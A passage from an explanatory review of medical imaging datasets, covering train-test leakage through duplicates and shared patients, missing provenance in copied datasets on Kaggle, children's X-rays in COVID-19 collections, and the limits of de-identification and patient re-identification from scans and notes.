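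Another possibility is that the models could score well without memorising scans. Nickparvar's images without tumours come from a different source than those with tumours. A simple program given only file properties, such as size, dimensions and compression settings, distinguished the two groups with a balanced accuracy of 95.9%. The nine models did not receive these properties, but the pixels may contain other traces of the source. If those traces are enough for a high score, having trained on a particular scan adds little to it.

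The training data contained near-duplicates of 28.8% of the test images, but the scores barely changed when Vangala and colleagues removed them. A stable score is therefore not evidence that a dataset has no duplicates.

### Leakage without duplicates

A dataset can also have leakage even if no image in it is a copy of another. An MRI examination produces many slices through the same head, and two neighbouring slices through a tumour contain nearly the same information. Part of the Nickparvar dataset comes from an earlier release of 3,064 slices from only 233 patients, or about 13 slices each. Vangala and colleagues traced 201 of the test images to that release, which has a code for each patient, but could not check the rest. For 192 of the 201 (95.5%), the training set contains another slice from the same patient.

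*Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) examines the earlier release. The audit found no exact duplicates and little evidence of near-duplicates between patients. Models still had higher balanced accuracy when the data were split by image than when each patient's slices were kept together. A further experiment with a fixed test set did not establish how much of this difference came from testing on patients whose other slices were in the training data. The makers of this dataset could have truthfully reported that they found no exact copies, even though a random split of the images would have put the same patients in both the training and test sets.

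Such overlap can also be very large in public datasets of microscope slides, according to *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026). In WSI-Bench, the training and test parts share 83.1% of their cases. WSI-VQA properly separates its own training and test patients, but every patient in its test part also appears in WSI-Bench's training part. A developer who trains a model on WSI-Bench and tests it on WSI-VQA would therefore test it only on patients it had seen in training.

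### When repeated images are legitimate

Several images of the same patient can be useful. Follow-up scans show whether a tumour has grown, photographs from different angles help a model recognise a lesion in any position, and CT scans before and after a contrast injection help radiologists diagnose liver cancer. Dataset makers who deleted all but one image per patient would lose this information.

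Makers who include such images on purpose might reasonably answer "no" to the question about redundancies, since each image adds something. But a user who reads only that answer may split the dataset at random and put images of the same patient in both the training and test sets. Makers should therefore disclose the number of patients or lesions as well as the number of images, and give each patient a code that links their images. They should also mark follow-up images, record the time between images, and state whether their own training and test sets share any patients.

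A patient code can link slices without identifying the patient. The release of 3,064 brain slices uses arbitrary values for this. The Nickparvar and SARTAJ datasets do not include these codes, so Vangala and colleagues had to recover them by matching images.

Knowing when each photograph was taken would help with borderline cases. Abhishek and colleagues found two pairs of photographs in HAM10000 that look almost the same but have different lesion numbers and differ slightly in shape. Each pair may show one lesion at two visits or two similar lesions, and the pictures alone aren't enough to tell which.

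For accidental copies, makers should report their search method and threshold, which other datasets they searched, how many copies they found, and whether they removed them. For HAM10000, a useful answer would be that the 10,015 photographs show at most 7,470 lesions, that the metadata links photographs of the same lesion, and that a review of the 1,000 most similar pairs found 18 missing links. A developer could use that answer to divide the photographs correctly.

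## Where did the images and records come from?

A perceptual hash can show that two datasets contain the same scan, but not which dataset had it first, which hospital made it or how it has been altered since. That information has to come from a provenance record.

### What a full record contains

A full provenance record gives the hospital, the dates, the rule for selecting patients, the consent or ethical approval, every later change to the data, and the licence. Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues (2021), in *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias*, looked for this kind of information in public datasets of chest X-rays from COVID-19 patients. They found more than a hundred, but only nine were documented well enough for a proper assessment of bias.

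| Part of the record | What it helps a user judge | Disclosed for |
|---|---|---|
| Region of origin | Whether the patients resemble the user's own | 8 of 9 |
| Study dates | Which tests and treatments were in use | 3 of 9 |
| How the makers selected patients | Who is missing | 6 of 9 |
| Ethical approval | Whether the makers were allowed to share the data | 5 of 9 |
| Processing of the images | What differs from the original scans | 7 of 9 |
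| Terms of use | What the user may do with the data | 7 of 9 |

These are original releases, and the best documented of the hundred. Much of the information disappears when other people copy the data. In *Copycats*, a study of how medical imaging datasets spread online, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) explain that original releases typically include details such as age and sex, while copies on sharing sites often have only the images and disease labels, because a developer needs nothing else to train a model.

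Changing the file format also loses information. Hospitals store scans as DICOM files, which have a header with details of the scanner and the patient. Of the nine COVID-19 datasets, only the six that supply DICOM files disclose the scanner or other device. MedMNIST, the family of small benchmarks that includes DermaMNIST, has no details of patients' age or sex, the scanner, or which images show the same patient.

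Later corrections may never reach a copy of a dataset. The makers of LIDC-IDRI, a dataset of lung CT scans, point out errors and updated labels in red text on its website, but someone who downloads the scans elsewhere will not see these notices. Even an original dataset can become separated from its documentation. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues report in *In the Picture* that some of the makers of CheXpert, a large chest X-ray dataset, helped write a datasheet for it after its release, but the dataset's own page does not link to the datasheet.

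### Reuse as a graph

Kirchhoff and colleagues describe the reuse of datasets as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a dataset, and an arrow from one to another means that the second contains or derives from data in the first. They trace LiTS, a dataset of CT scans of the liver, along two routes:

- LiTS → AbdomenCT-1K → AbdomenAtlas 1.1
- LiTS → CT-ORG → AbdomenAtlas 1.1

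Unless someone removes the duplicates, a scan that arrives by both routes appears twice in AbdomenAtlas 1.1. In general, a dataset collection can contain as many copies of a scan as there are routes to it from the original dataset. These routes are harder to trace when a dataset has more than one name. LiTS was also released as MSD03, one part of a ten-part benchmark called the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, so a search for "LiTS" in a list of sources could miss it. Kirchhoff and colleagues use the example to show that even careful makers have to trace such overlaps by hand, not to accuse the makers of AbdomenAtlas of carelessness.

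The graph also gives a test of whether a developer can safely train a model on dataset A and test it on dataset B. Let anc(A) be A itself together with every dataset from which a chain of arrows leads to A. The two datasets are certain to be separate only if

anc(A) ∩ anc(B) = ∅

that is, if they have no source in common. FLARE23 and DAP-Atlas, two collections of scans, fail this test because both include a dataset called AutoPET. A developer who trains a model on FLARE23 and tests it on DAP-Atlas may therefore be testing it on patients it has already seen, under a different name. A common source does not prove an overlap, since two collections may take different scans from it, but it tells the developer where to check.

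The test works only if the graph is complete, because a missing arrow makes related datasets look separate. Kirchhoff and colleagues list 12 earlier dataset collections and rate the provenance information as "limited" for ten of them. For the other two, the provenance information consists of file names. The composition of FLARE24 and FLARE25, two of the 12, is unpublished. Searching for duplicates can't fully replace this information. If datasets B and C share a scan, B may have copied it from C, C from B, or both from a dataset that the search did not include.

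Some published studies have tested models on data that overlapped with their training data. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 61 papers on models that diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course from chest scans. Thirteen reported a test on outside data, but in one of them the "outside" dataset included both of the team's training datasets. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues found a similar case, in which a team trained a model on a popular GitHub collection of COVID-19 images, compiled by Joseph Paul Cohen and others, and validated it on X-rays from a Hannover hospital that were already in that collection.

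### Copies on Kaggle and Hugging Face

Many of these copies are on Kaggle and Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a dataset. In *Copycats*, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues examined the ten most cited medical datasets on a website that catalogued machine-learning papers, along with some other popular ones. Their main case is the ISIC archive of skin photographs. In May 2024 they found 27 related datasets on Hugging Face and 640 on Kaggle. The Kaggle versions took up 2.35 TB, about 60 times the 38 GB of the original competition datasets. Some had cropped images or extra annotations, but several versions with about 13,000 downloads did not name the original source or give a licence.

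In October 2024 they counted copies and derivatives of other datasets on Kaggle:

| Original dataset | Original size | Versions on Kaggle | Total size on Kaggle | With a licence | With any description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 3 GB | 141 | 468 GB | 43% | 27% |
| BraTS (brain tumours) | about 52 GB | 383 | 7.3 TB | 30% | 92% |
| NIH-CXR14 (chest X-rays) | 42 GB | 47 | 655 GB | 60% | 98% |
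| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 440 GB | 47 | 342 GB | 19% | 11% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 554 GB | 13 | 62 GB | 46% | 23% |

The licence stated for a dataset may be wrong. HAM10000's makers released it under a single licence, which prohibits commercial use, but the versions on Kaggle have 11 different kinds of licence. PhysioNet, the official host of MIMIC-CXR, requires users to accept a data use agreement, but people who download a version from Kaggle may never see it. The catalogue of papers listed a licence of unknown origin for DRIVE, a dataset of retinal photographs, whose makers told Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues that they had never specified one.

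Descriptions can be wrong or useless too. One person uploaded a set of breast X-rays with the explanation "I'm just uploading here this data as a backup". A dataset titled "ACDC lung" contains images of hearts, probably because two medical imaging competitions, one on hearts and one on lungs, share an abbreviation. One version of a Brazilian skin dataset contains images from ISIC.

Identifiers are often missing as well. A permanent identifier, such as a DOI, can specify the exact version of a dataset used in a paper, but papers often cite only a name or web address. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found that patient codes, which help prevent leakage, were clearly reported for six of the ten original datasets. For the copies, users often have to download the whole dataset to find out whether it includes patient codes.

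Kaggle gives each dataset a usability score, which affects its position in search results and can earn it the tag "well-documented". The score is based on 11 items, such as a cover image, a subtitle, a licence and a file description. Only one item is provenance, and, as in the surveys of completeness, an entry seems to count even if it doesn't help anyone find the source. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found problems even in datasets that scored 100%, and they quote "uses internet sources" as an example of a provenance entry.

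The counts of copies are approximate because the team searched by name, which would have missed renamed copies, and kept a few entries that were trained models or that they could not identify. They did not ask either company for its view.

The platforms show little sign of having solved these problems since. Both had adopted the machine-readable Croissant format by the time of the study, but many documentation fields were still empty. Two years later, Kirchhoff and colleagues, whose 1,034 datasets include some from both platforms, write that public medical imaging datasets "rarely provide complete lineage information". Their statement also covers old datasets and other websites, so new uploads to the two platforms may have improved.

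Researchers also still use copies of datasets from Kaggle, though some disclose this. *Code-Free AutoML for Binary Classification of Fractured and Non-fractured Bone Radiographs* (2026) describes a model trained on a Kaggle derivative of an earlier dataset and cites both, so readers can compare them.

### Children's X-rays in COVID-19 datasets

Alderman and colleagues found older X-rays of children in COVID-19 datasets, some of them included without acknowledgment. One common source of such images is a collection from a children's hospital in Guangzhou, China. According to *Analyzing inter-reader variability affecting deep ensemble learning for COVID-19 detection*, it has 5,856 X-rays of children aged one to five: 1,583 of normal lungs, 2,780 of bacterial pneumonia and 1,493 of viral pneumonia. Developers training models to recognise COVID-19 needed X-rays of people without it, and these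 were easy to get. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues found that the Guangzhou collection was the pre-pandemic dataset used most often in 201 papers on COVID-19 X-rays.

The COVID-19 patients in these studies were mostly adults. During training, a model picks up any difference between the two groups, and telling a toddler's chest from an adult's is easier than recognising the faint shadows of an infection. If all the COVID-19 patients are adults and all the others are children, a model that labels every adult "COVID-19" will be right every time, even on new test images from the same two groups.

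If a hospital used this model on 1,000 adults, 100 of whom had COVID-19, it would flag all 1,000, and 900 of those alarms would be false. It would also miss every infected child. Michael Roberts, who led the review of 61 papers, told Diagnostic Imaging, in *Image-Based Machine Learning Models for COVID-19 Diagnosis Not Suitable for Clinical Use*, that all such a model could usefully do "was to tell the difference between children and adults".

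Developers cannot correct for age if the people with and without COVID-19 do not overlap in age, because age and diagnosis then carry exactly the same information. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues know of no method that works in this extreme case. If some of the people without COVID-19 are adults, developers can compare adults with adults, but only if they know which images show adults. They lack that information when a dataset does not disclose that it includes children's X-rays.

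### Tracing the COVID-19 Radiography Database

The COVID-19 Radiography Database is one of the most widely used collections of this kind. Chowdhury, Rahman and colleagues (2020) describe its first version in *Can AI help in screening Viral and COVID-19 pneumonia?* It had 423 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, which came from these sources:

| Source | X-rays |
|---|---|
| Cohen's collection on GitHub | 134 |
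| A thread posted online by a doctor in Spain | 103 |
| The Italian Society of Medical and Interventional Radiology | 94 |
| 43 published articles | 60 |
| Radiopaedia, a teaching website | 32 |

This is more detail than most uploaders give, and Chowdhury and colleagues also compared the images from articles with Cohen's collection to avoid duplicates. But doctors generally publish cases like these to teach colleagues, so the cases are not a representative sample of patients. The 103 images in the Spanish thread show only 50 cases, so a random split could put images of the same case in both the training and test sets.

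The database also had 1,579 normal X-rays and 1,485 of viral pneumonia. Chowdhury and colleagues took them from a 2018 competition of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) and from a Kaggle dataset called "Chest X-Ray Images (pneumonia)", which by their count had 1,341 normal images and 1,345 of viral pneumonia. They don't mention in their description of the database that the patients in the Kaggle dataset were children, but Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues identify them as the Guangzhou children.

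The size of a later release supports this. *Exploring the Effect of Image Enhancement Techniques on COVID-19 Detection* (2020), a later paper from the same project, uses 18,479 X-rays, including 8,851 normal ones. That is exactly the number of normal images in the RSNA dataset. The public release has 21,165 images according to Dataset Ninja's *COVID-19 Dataset*, a catalogue page that gives the licence as "unknown". The difference is

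21,165 − 18,479 = 2,686 = 1,341 + 1,345

Chowdhury and colleagues counted 1,341 normal and 1,345 viral pneumonia images in the children's dataset. The release also has 1,345 viral pneumonia images, and its 10,192 normal images equal 1,341 plus 8,851. So about 13% of its normal images, and all of those labelled viral pneumonia, almost certainly show children aged one to five. Users have to compare several documents to work this out, though the dataset's description could have stated it in one line.

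A similar calculation shows how much age could have helped a model on the first version. If Chowdhury and colleagues used all 1,341 normal images of children, and all the COVID-19 patients were adults, a model that labelled every adult "COVID-19" and every child "normal" would be right on 1,764 of the 2,002 images in those two groups, or 88%. Their best model reached 99.7%, so it must have used something besides age.

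Some of the rest may be signs of disease, but the model could also have recognised where the images came from. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model identified the source dataset of X-rays more than 90% of the time from the images' borders, which show no lung disease. Because the images with and without COVID-19 came from different sources, replacing the children with adults from another hospital would fix only part of the problem.

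The database has also become a source for other collections, including the popular COVIDx. COVIDx also takes images directly from Cohen's collection, so some of Cohen's images can reach it by two routes, just as LiTS images can reach AbdomenAtlas.

Copying can also hide how doctors made a diagnosis. In the review by Roberts and colleagues, 32 papers used private data and 32 used public data, including three that used both. In 23 of the papers with private data, the diagnosis of COVID-19 was based on a laboratory test. For 27 of the papers with public data, the reviewers could not judge the risk of bias in the diagnoses because the papers had adopted the labels that came with the images.

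### Who made the labels?

The provenance of labels is often even harder to find. *VIDS* scores its four well-known datasets for label provenance on five items: who made each label, their qualifications, the software they used, the date, and whether anyone reviewed the result. An item earns one point if the information is in a structured file and half a point if it is available in another form.

| Dataset | Provenance score out of 5 |
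|---|---|
| LIDC-IDRI | 1.0 |
| BraTS | 0.5 |
| CheXpert | 0 |
| Medical Segmentation Decathlon | 0 |

The average is about 0.4. None of the five items concerns the hospital, the patients or the dates of the scans, so this average doesn't show that almost nothing is known about where these datasets came from. The scorers, who also propose the standard, chose both the items and the file format that earns full marks. CheXpert's zero seems harsh, because a published program extracted its labels from radiologists' reports, and that could arguably count as naming the software under the half-point rule.

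A high score would not guarantee complete provenance either. *VIDS* converted 100 LIDC-IDRI scans to its own format, and the result passed all 21 of its automatic checks. But the dataset's original makers had removed the radiologists' identities, so the converted files name only a "LIDC-IDRI Radiologist Panel". The conversion makes this gap easy to see, but a user still cannot tell which radiologist drew which outline.

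### Reasons for leaving provenance out

Patient privacy is the most serious reason to withhold provenance. *In the Picture* notes that even anonymised data can carry a risk of re-identification, and that this conflicts with the need for detailed metadata. A small hospital's name, an exact date and a rare disease could together identify one person. But dataset makers can still publish less precise details, such as the year instead of the day, or the region instead of the hospital.

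Dataset creators can often name the hospital too. Winther, Laser and colleagues (2021) anonymised the Hannover X-rays for their *COVID-19 Image Repository* and avoided DICOM files for privacy reasons, but they still disclose the medical school, the department, the licence and a permanent identifier. A catalogue entry from the RSNA, *COVID-19 Study Datasets (M Health Fairview, IU, Emory, and public sources)*, names the hospitals in its title and lists the public datasets that make up the rest of the collection.

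Dataset makers can disclose that a group of patients were children without compromising their privacy. "Aged one to five" describes thousands of children in the Guangzhou collection and identifies none of them. If makers consider children's scans too sensitive to publish openly, they can restrict access. Such restrictions forced Erdman and colleagues to exclude most of the childhood cancer datasets in one large archive from their review. Makers can also easily protect the privacy of the radiologists who made the labels by using codes such as "reader 3", which still let users check whether one reader's labels differ from the others'.

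A contract with a hospital may forbid a dataset's makers to name the hospital. They can still say that a contract prevents them, and it may allow them to give the country, the type of hospital and the years. Competition organisers may withhold the source of their test images because teams could look up the answers if they knew which public dataset the images came from. This justifies secrecy only until the competition ends, because researchers who reuse the data afterwards need to know which other datasets it overlaps with.

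Sometimes a dataset's makers do not know where its contents came from. Kirchhoff and colleagues point out that someone assembling a collection may know where they downloaded a dataset and which paper to cite, but not how its makers put it together. Recording the origin as "unknown" is still useful when the record is lost, because developers then know that the data may overlap with their test set. Anyone who copies a dataset at least knows which page they copied it from, and neither privacy nor lost records would usually justify leaving out that link.

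## Can patients be identified, and is the data sensitive?

Naming a hospital endangers privacy only if someone could use the name to identify a patient. A datasheet has one question about whether patients can be identified and another about whether the data is sensitive. Dataset makers often answer the sensitivity question as if it were about identification. FEDMEKI, for example, gives the de-identification of its sources as the reason for answering "no" on sensitive data.

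### Sensitive data and identifiable data

Sensitivity depends on what the data is about. A scan of a lung tumour is health data even without a name on it, and the datasheet's question counts health data as sensitive.

Whether a patient can be identified also depends on what else an observer knows. A neighbour may recognise a 71-year-old man with lung cancer from a record that might not identify him to a stranger. Dataset makers therefore can't tell whether patients are identifiable by examining only their own files.

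Privacy law may explain some of the confusion. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category with extra protection, and replacing names with codes is not enough to remove that protection. But the regulation does not cover truly anonymous data. In the United States, the health-privacy rule does not restrict de-identified data, according to guidance from HHS, the federal health department. A maker who answers "no" on sensitive data may therefore mean only that no privacy law applies.

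### De-identified, pseudonymised and anonymous data

Pseudonymised data has a code in place of each name, and anyone who holds the key can recover the names. Data is anonymous if nobody could reasonably be expected to connect it with a person. "De-identified" means only that the makers removed or masked identifying details, so they can be sure that their data is de-identified without knowing whether it is anonymous.

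The US rule under HIPAA, a 1996 law, allows two methods of de-identifying patient data. Under Safe Harbor, a hospital removes 18 types of identifier, including names, record numbers, full-face photographs, most places smaller than a state, and every part of a date except the year. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. Under Expert Determination, a person with statistical expertise concludes that the risk of identification is "very small" and documents the analysis. The US health department (HHS) sets no number for "very small" and acknowledges that the remaining risk under both methods is "not zero". A dataset maker who answers "no" when asked whether individuals can be identified is therefore claiming more than either method can support.

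Under EU law, whether data is personal depends on who holds it, not on such a list of identifiers. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerned comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank, which an EU agency had passed to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. The court held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person". It can be personal for the agency that holds the key but not for a recipient who cannot identify the people who commented. The case fell under the regulation for EU institutions, whose definition of personal data is identical to the GDPR's, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025).

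In November 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the GDPR's definition of personal data. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a February 2026 draft from the Council, which represents the member states, removed the revision. The Council's draft of 21 May also omits it, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The court's test is hard to apply to a dataset that anyone can download, because its makers don't know who the recipients are or what other data they hold.

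### How a combination singles out a patient

In this invented table, no single fact about age, sex or month of admission picks out one patient.

| Record | Age | Sex | Month of admission | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | Female | March | Asthma |
| B | 34 | Female | March | Pneumonia |
| C | 71 | Male | March | Lung cancer |
| D | 71 | Male | June | Heart failure |
| E | 71 | Male | June | Heart failure |

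Three patients are 71, three are men and three arrived in March, but only record C fits all three descriptions. Anyone who knows that a man in the table is 71 and arrived in March learns that he has lung cancer. Age, sex and month are quasi-identifiers, which may identify someone in combination. Safe Harbor would not allow this table, because it includes the month of admission.

A table is *k*-anonymous if every record shares its combination of quasi-identifiers with at least *k* − 1 others. Someone who knows only a patient's quasi-identifiers then has at most a 1/*k* chance of picking the right record. Record C is in a group of one, so *k* = 1 here. Deleting the month leaves a group of two women and a group of three men, which raises *k* to 2 but hides any seasonal pattern in the illnesses.

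Records D and E are open to a homogeneity attack, which *k*-anonymity doesn't prevent. An observer can't tell the two records apart, but both patients have heart failure, so anyone looking for a 71-year-old man admitted in June learns his diagnosis without knowing which record is his.

To identify a patient from a unique record in a dataset, an observer needs a second source that contains names and a way to connect the two, according to HHS. In HHS's example, a dataset includes one 25-year-old man from a region where five such men live. Without further information, nobody could tell which of the five he is.

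More detailed records make patients easier to identify. HHS quotes estimates that the combination of year of birth, sex and the first three digits of a postcode is unique for about 0.04% of US residents, while the combination of full date of birth, sex and five-digit postcode is unique for more than half.

Patients have been identified in practice. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, cite a study of Washington State hospital discharge data that contained no names or addresses. The study used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to a single record each.

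### Group sizes among 119,871 patients

Wei, Benson and Capan (2025), in *An Analytical Approach to Privacy and Performance Trade-Offs in Healthcare Data Sharing*, studied the records of 119,871 adults who visited two US hospitals between July 2013 and December 2015. The data already complied with HIPAA. They treated six of the 106 variables as quasi-identifiers: age, gender, race, ethnicity, days in hospital and number of visits. They classed another 30, all about past illnesses, as sensitive. They grouped patients who matched on all six quasi-identifiers and measured the size of each group.

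| Patients | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In a group of fewer than 20 | 56,113 | 47% |
| In a group of fewer than 10 | 41,445 | 35% |
| Open to a homogeneity attack | 14,937 | 12% |

Nobody tried to name these patients. The figures show how many would be exposed to an observer who knew all six facts, and few people know the exact length of someone's hospital stay. Some patients were at greater risk than others. Nearly all patients with more than two visits were in groups of fewer than ten, as were almost all Hispanic or Latino patients and nearly half of those over 70.

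Wei and colleagues conclude that *k*-anonymity offers limited protection, because applying it with *k* = 5 reduced the number of patients in groups of fewer than ten by less than 20%. This is a harsh test, since *k* = 5 guarantees only groups of at least five. Setting *k* = 10 necessarily reduced the number to zero. The homogeneity problem was harder to eliminate. It still exposed 320 patients at *k* = 20, while two more advanced methods left none exposed. They also trained models to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With their own method, the models' precision and recall changed by only about 2%.

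Dataset makers could instead delete the patients in small groups, but these patients are often sicker than the rest. Wei and colleagues balanced a subset of the data by demographics and found that 21% of patients in groups of fewer than ten had sepsis, compared with 17% overall. Models trained without the exposed patients were less accurate.

### Matching chest X-rays

A picture of someone's anatomy can also help identify them. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature*, studied ChestX-ray14, a public dataset of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its makers had replaced names with numbers and covered personal details in the images with black boxes. Packhäuser and colleagues trained a neural network to judge whether two X-rays show the same person, then tested it on 100,000 pairs from patients it had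 not seen in training.

| | Judged the same patient | Judged different patients |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 pairs from the same patient | 46,434 | 3,566 |
| 50,000 pairs from different patients | 889 | 49,111 |

The network was correct about 95.5% of the time. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a same-patient pair above a different-patient pair, was 0.994; guessing would give 0.5. Another version still recognised 86% of same-patient pairs taken 12 years apart. The network relied mainly on the shape of the lungs and ribs.

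In a real search, nearly all pairs of images come from different patients. The network wrongly matched 1.8% of such pairs, so comparing one X-ray with 100,000 images of other people would produce about 1,800 false matches. Ranking images by similarity works much better. In a second experiment, the most similar image showed the same patient 99.6% of the time in ChestX-ray14, 94% in CheXpert and 88% in Cohen's COVID-19 collection. But a ranking always has a top image, even if the patient isn't in the dataset.

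These experiments linked images to other images but did not reveal any patient's name. Packhäuser and colleagues stress that an observer would first need an X-ray of a known person, for example from a data breach, to name someone. Linking can still harm privacy, because the same patient may appear in several datasets with different details in each. It could also help auditors find patients shared between training and test sets that lack patient codes.

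Some of the signal may come from the equipment. In *LAPIS*, Paul, Shovo and Sidibé (2026) ran a similar test on compressed and reconstructed X-rays. The AUC fell from 0.961 to 0.921 when the different-patient pairs had similar acquisition settings. Most of the signal remained, so removing names and visible text from chest X-rays is not enough to justify an unqualified "no" when a dataset's maker is asked whether patients can be identified.

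### What protecting images costs

To hide a patient's identity in an X-ray, a program has to change the picture, and it may also remove signs of disease. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantics versus Identity*, compared six methods, each set so that a matching program found the right patient only 10% of the time. They measured diagnostic performance by AUC, here as a percentage. Their own method did best, but its cost varied widely:

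| Dataset | AUC with original images | AUC with protected images |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 87.2 | 86.1 |
| ChestX-ray14 (chest X-rays) | 84.8 | 73.7 |
| EyePACS (photographs of the retina) | 81.5 | 65.2 |

*Towards All-in-One Medical Image Re-Identification* (2025) reports a smaller drop in diagnostic accuracy, from 81.24% to 80.67%, after a program removed identifying features. But how well a defence works depends on the attacker. Paul and colleagues point out that researchers usually test defences with matching programs that have never seen protected images. Such a program may fail because the images look unfamiliar, even if they still contain identifying features.

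They therefore trained their matchers on protected images. An earlier defence, PriCheXy-Net, had reportedly lowered the AUC for matching to 0.577, close to guessing. Against the retrained matchers, the AUC was 0.784 for linking a protected image to its own original and 0.826 for linking it to another X-ray of the same patient.

Their own method, LAPIS, lowered the matching score to 0.791, from 0.961 for images that they had only compressed and reconstructed. The diagnostic AUC was 0.012 lower than for those images and 0.026 lower than for the originals. The drop was larger for emphysema, at 0.034. A matching score of 0.791 is still well above guessing, so even LAPIS does not make chest X-rays anonymous.

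### The MIDI-B challenge

Removing names and numbers from a scan is simpler than disguising anatomy, but it can also fail. Packhäuser and colleagues report that in 2017 Google cancelled the release of 100,000 chest X-rays two days before publication, after the US National Institutes of Health warned that they still contained personal information.

Outsiders can't normally test whether a tool removed every identifier, because they would need the original files. The organisers of the Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark (MIDI-B) solved this problem by inserting made-up names, dates and numbers into real scans that were already de-identified (Pei, Sutton and colleagues, 2025, *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge*). They also wrote an answer key of what a tool should remove, change or keep, so a program can score any tool without exposing a patient.

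Ten teams completed the test, which used 29,660 image files from 322 patients. They scored between 97.91% and 99.93% on the 581,265 actions in the answer key, but most of those actions involved keeping useful information or replacing file codes consistently. Only 5,816, or 1%, removed identifying text from the information stored with the image. Another 15 involved text burned into the picture itself.

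| Team | Overall score | Errors in 5,816 text removals | Errors in 15 burned-in items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 2 (highest score) | 99.93% | 142 (2.4%) | 11 |
| Team 5 | 99.91% | 103 (1.8%) | 0 |
| Team 8 | 99.68% | 1,338 (23%) | 0 |

An error could be partial, as when a tool removed a surname but left the first name. Still, Team 8 scored above 99% despite making errors in almost a quarter of the text removals. When Pei and colleagues weighted all ten kinds of action equally, Team 2's score fell to 92.39%, the eighth highest of the ten scores.

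Four teams made no errors on burned-in text, but with only 15 items, their true error rate could still be as high as 18% (the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/15)). Truong, Jimenez Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Selection of Large Multimodal Models as Engines*, tested three AI models on a larger set derived from MIDI-B, with 1,428 burned-in identifiers. The models found between 84% and 99% of them. Some errors came from misread digits, such as a date read as "28168730" instead of "20160730", which no longer looks like a date.

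A perfect MIDI-B score would not protect a patient against X-ray matching, because the challenge penalises tools that alter the rest of the picture, including the lungs and ribs that a matching program uses. Pei and colleagues describe their rules as proxies for the real-world risk of re-identification, which they call "indeterminable".

### Identifiers in clinical notes

Identifiers can appear anywhere in a doctor's free text, and a tool that finds them at one hospital may miss them at another. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a model that found only 39% of the names in nursing notes from a different source than its training data. Simpler dictionary-based tools found 97%.

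A removal rate also depends on what counts as an identifier. *Morpheus* (2026) discusses a reported rate of 99.2% for German clinical letters. That rate covered patients' names, birth dates, numbers and addresses, but not dates of care or names of institutions, which made up 254 of the 271 identifiers that the *Morpheus* tool missed in Greek text.

The human annotations used to score de-identification tools can also miss identifiers. Palacios and colleagues used 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston, in which trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Language models flagged 414 more, and an expert who reviewed 49 of these judged all 49 real. Many were local terms, such as abbreviations of the hospital's name. If all 414 are real, a tool that removed exactly what the annotators had marked would score 100% but leave 414 of the 5,736 identifiers (7%) in the notes. Some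 of the other 365 flagged terms may be false alarms, because the 49 came from the ten notes with the most disagreement.

Even a high rate can leave identifiers in many notes. The Houston notes had about 53 marked identifiers each. If a tool removes each one with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, the probability that it clears a whole note is

0.99⁵³ ≈ 0.59

About four notes in ten would then still contain at least one identifier. It would often be a date, since dates made up 72% of the total, but readers can't tell which kinds of identifier remain when makers report only "99% removed". Removing too much also causes harm. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) examines how much clinical information language models lose when they de-identify notes.

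### Answers that could be true

Although dataset makers can rarely rule out identification, they can know which identifiers they removed, how they removed them, and how often the method failed in a test. *CURA* (2026) covers the first two for the notes in MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston hospital database, but gives no failure rate. The curators followed Safe Harbor, removed or replaced details such as names, locations and serial numbers, and shifted the dates. Users must complete training and accept an agreement.

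For an invented dataset of chest X-rays and notes, makers could support answers like these:

| Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Sensitive data | "Yes. The dataset contains X-rays, diagnoses and clinical notes." |
| Identifying individuals directly | "We removed names, record numbers and exact dates with this program. Two reviewers read 600 randomly chosen notes and found an identifier in four." |
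| Identifying individuals in combination with other data | "At least 12 patients share each combination of age band, sex and year. We did not test whether the X-rays can be matched to other images of the same patients." |

In the last answer, the maker admits a gap that a hospital needs to know about when deciding whether to restrict access. Makers should also date their answers, because a dataset can become easier to link even if its files don't change. HHS notes that some experts put a time limit on their determinations because technology and the available data change.

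## Do medical datasets lean on one kind of data?

Unimodal bias in a medical dataset can mean that the dataset holds only one modality, which anyone who opens it can see. It can also mean that a model can answer questions about the images from the text alone, and detecting this requires an experiment.

### Datasets with a single modality

A doctor who suspects pneumonia may consider a chest X-ray, the patient's temperature, a blood count and the medical history. A shadow on the X-ray could be infection, fluid or collapsed lung, and the doctor can often tell which from the other information. A developer who has only the X-rays cannot train a model to combine them with that information.

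It is hard to say what share of medical datasets have this limitation. The surveys described earlier chose their datasets by type of data, such as three-dimensional scans or ECGs, so their totals reflect those choices. A recent but much smaller count comes from Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues (2026), in *RadImageNet-VQA*, who listed the kinds of image in seven radiology datasets that pair images with questions:

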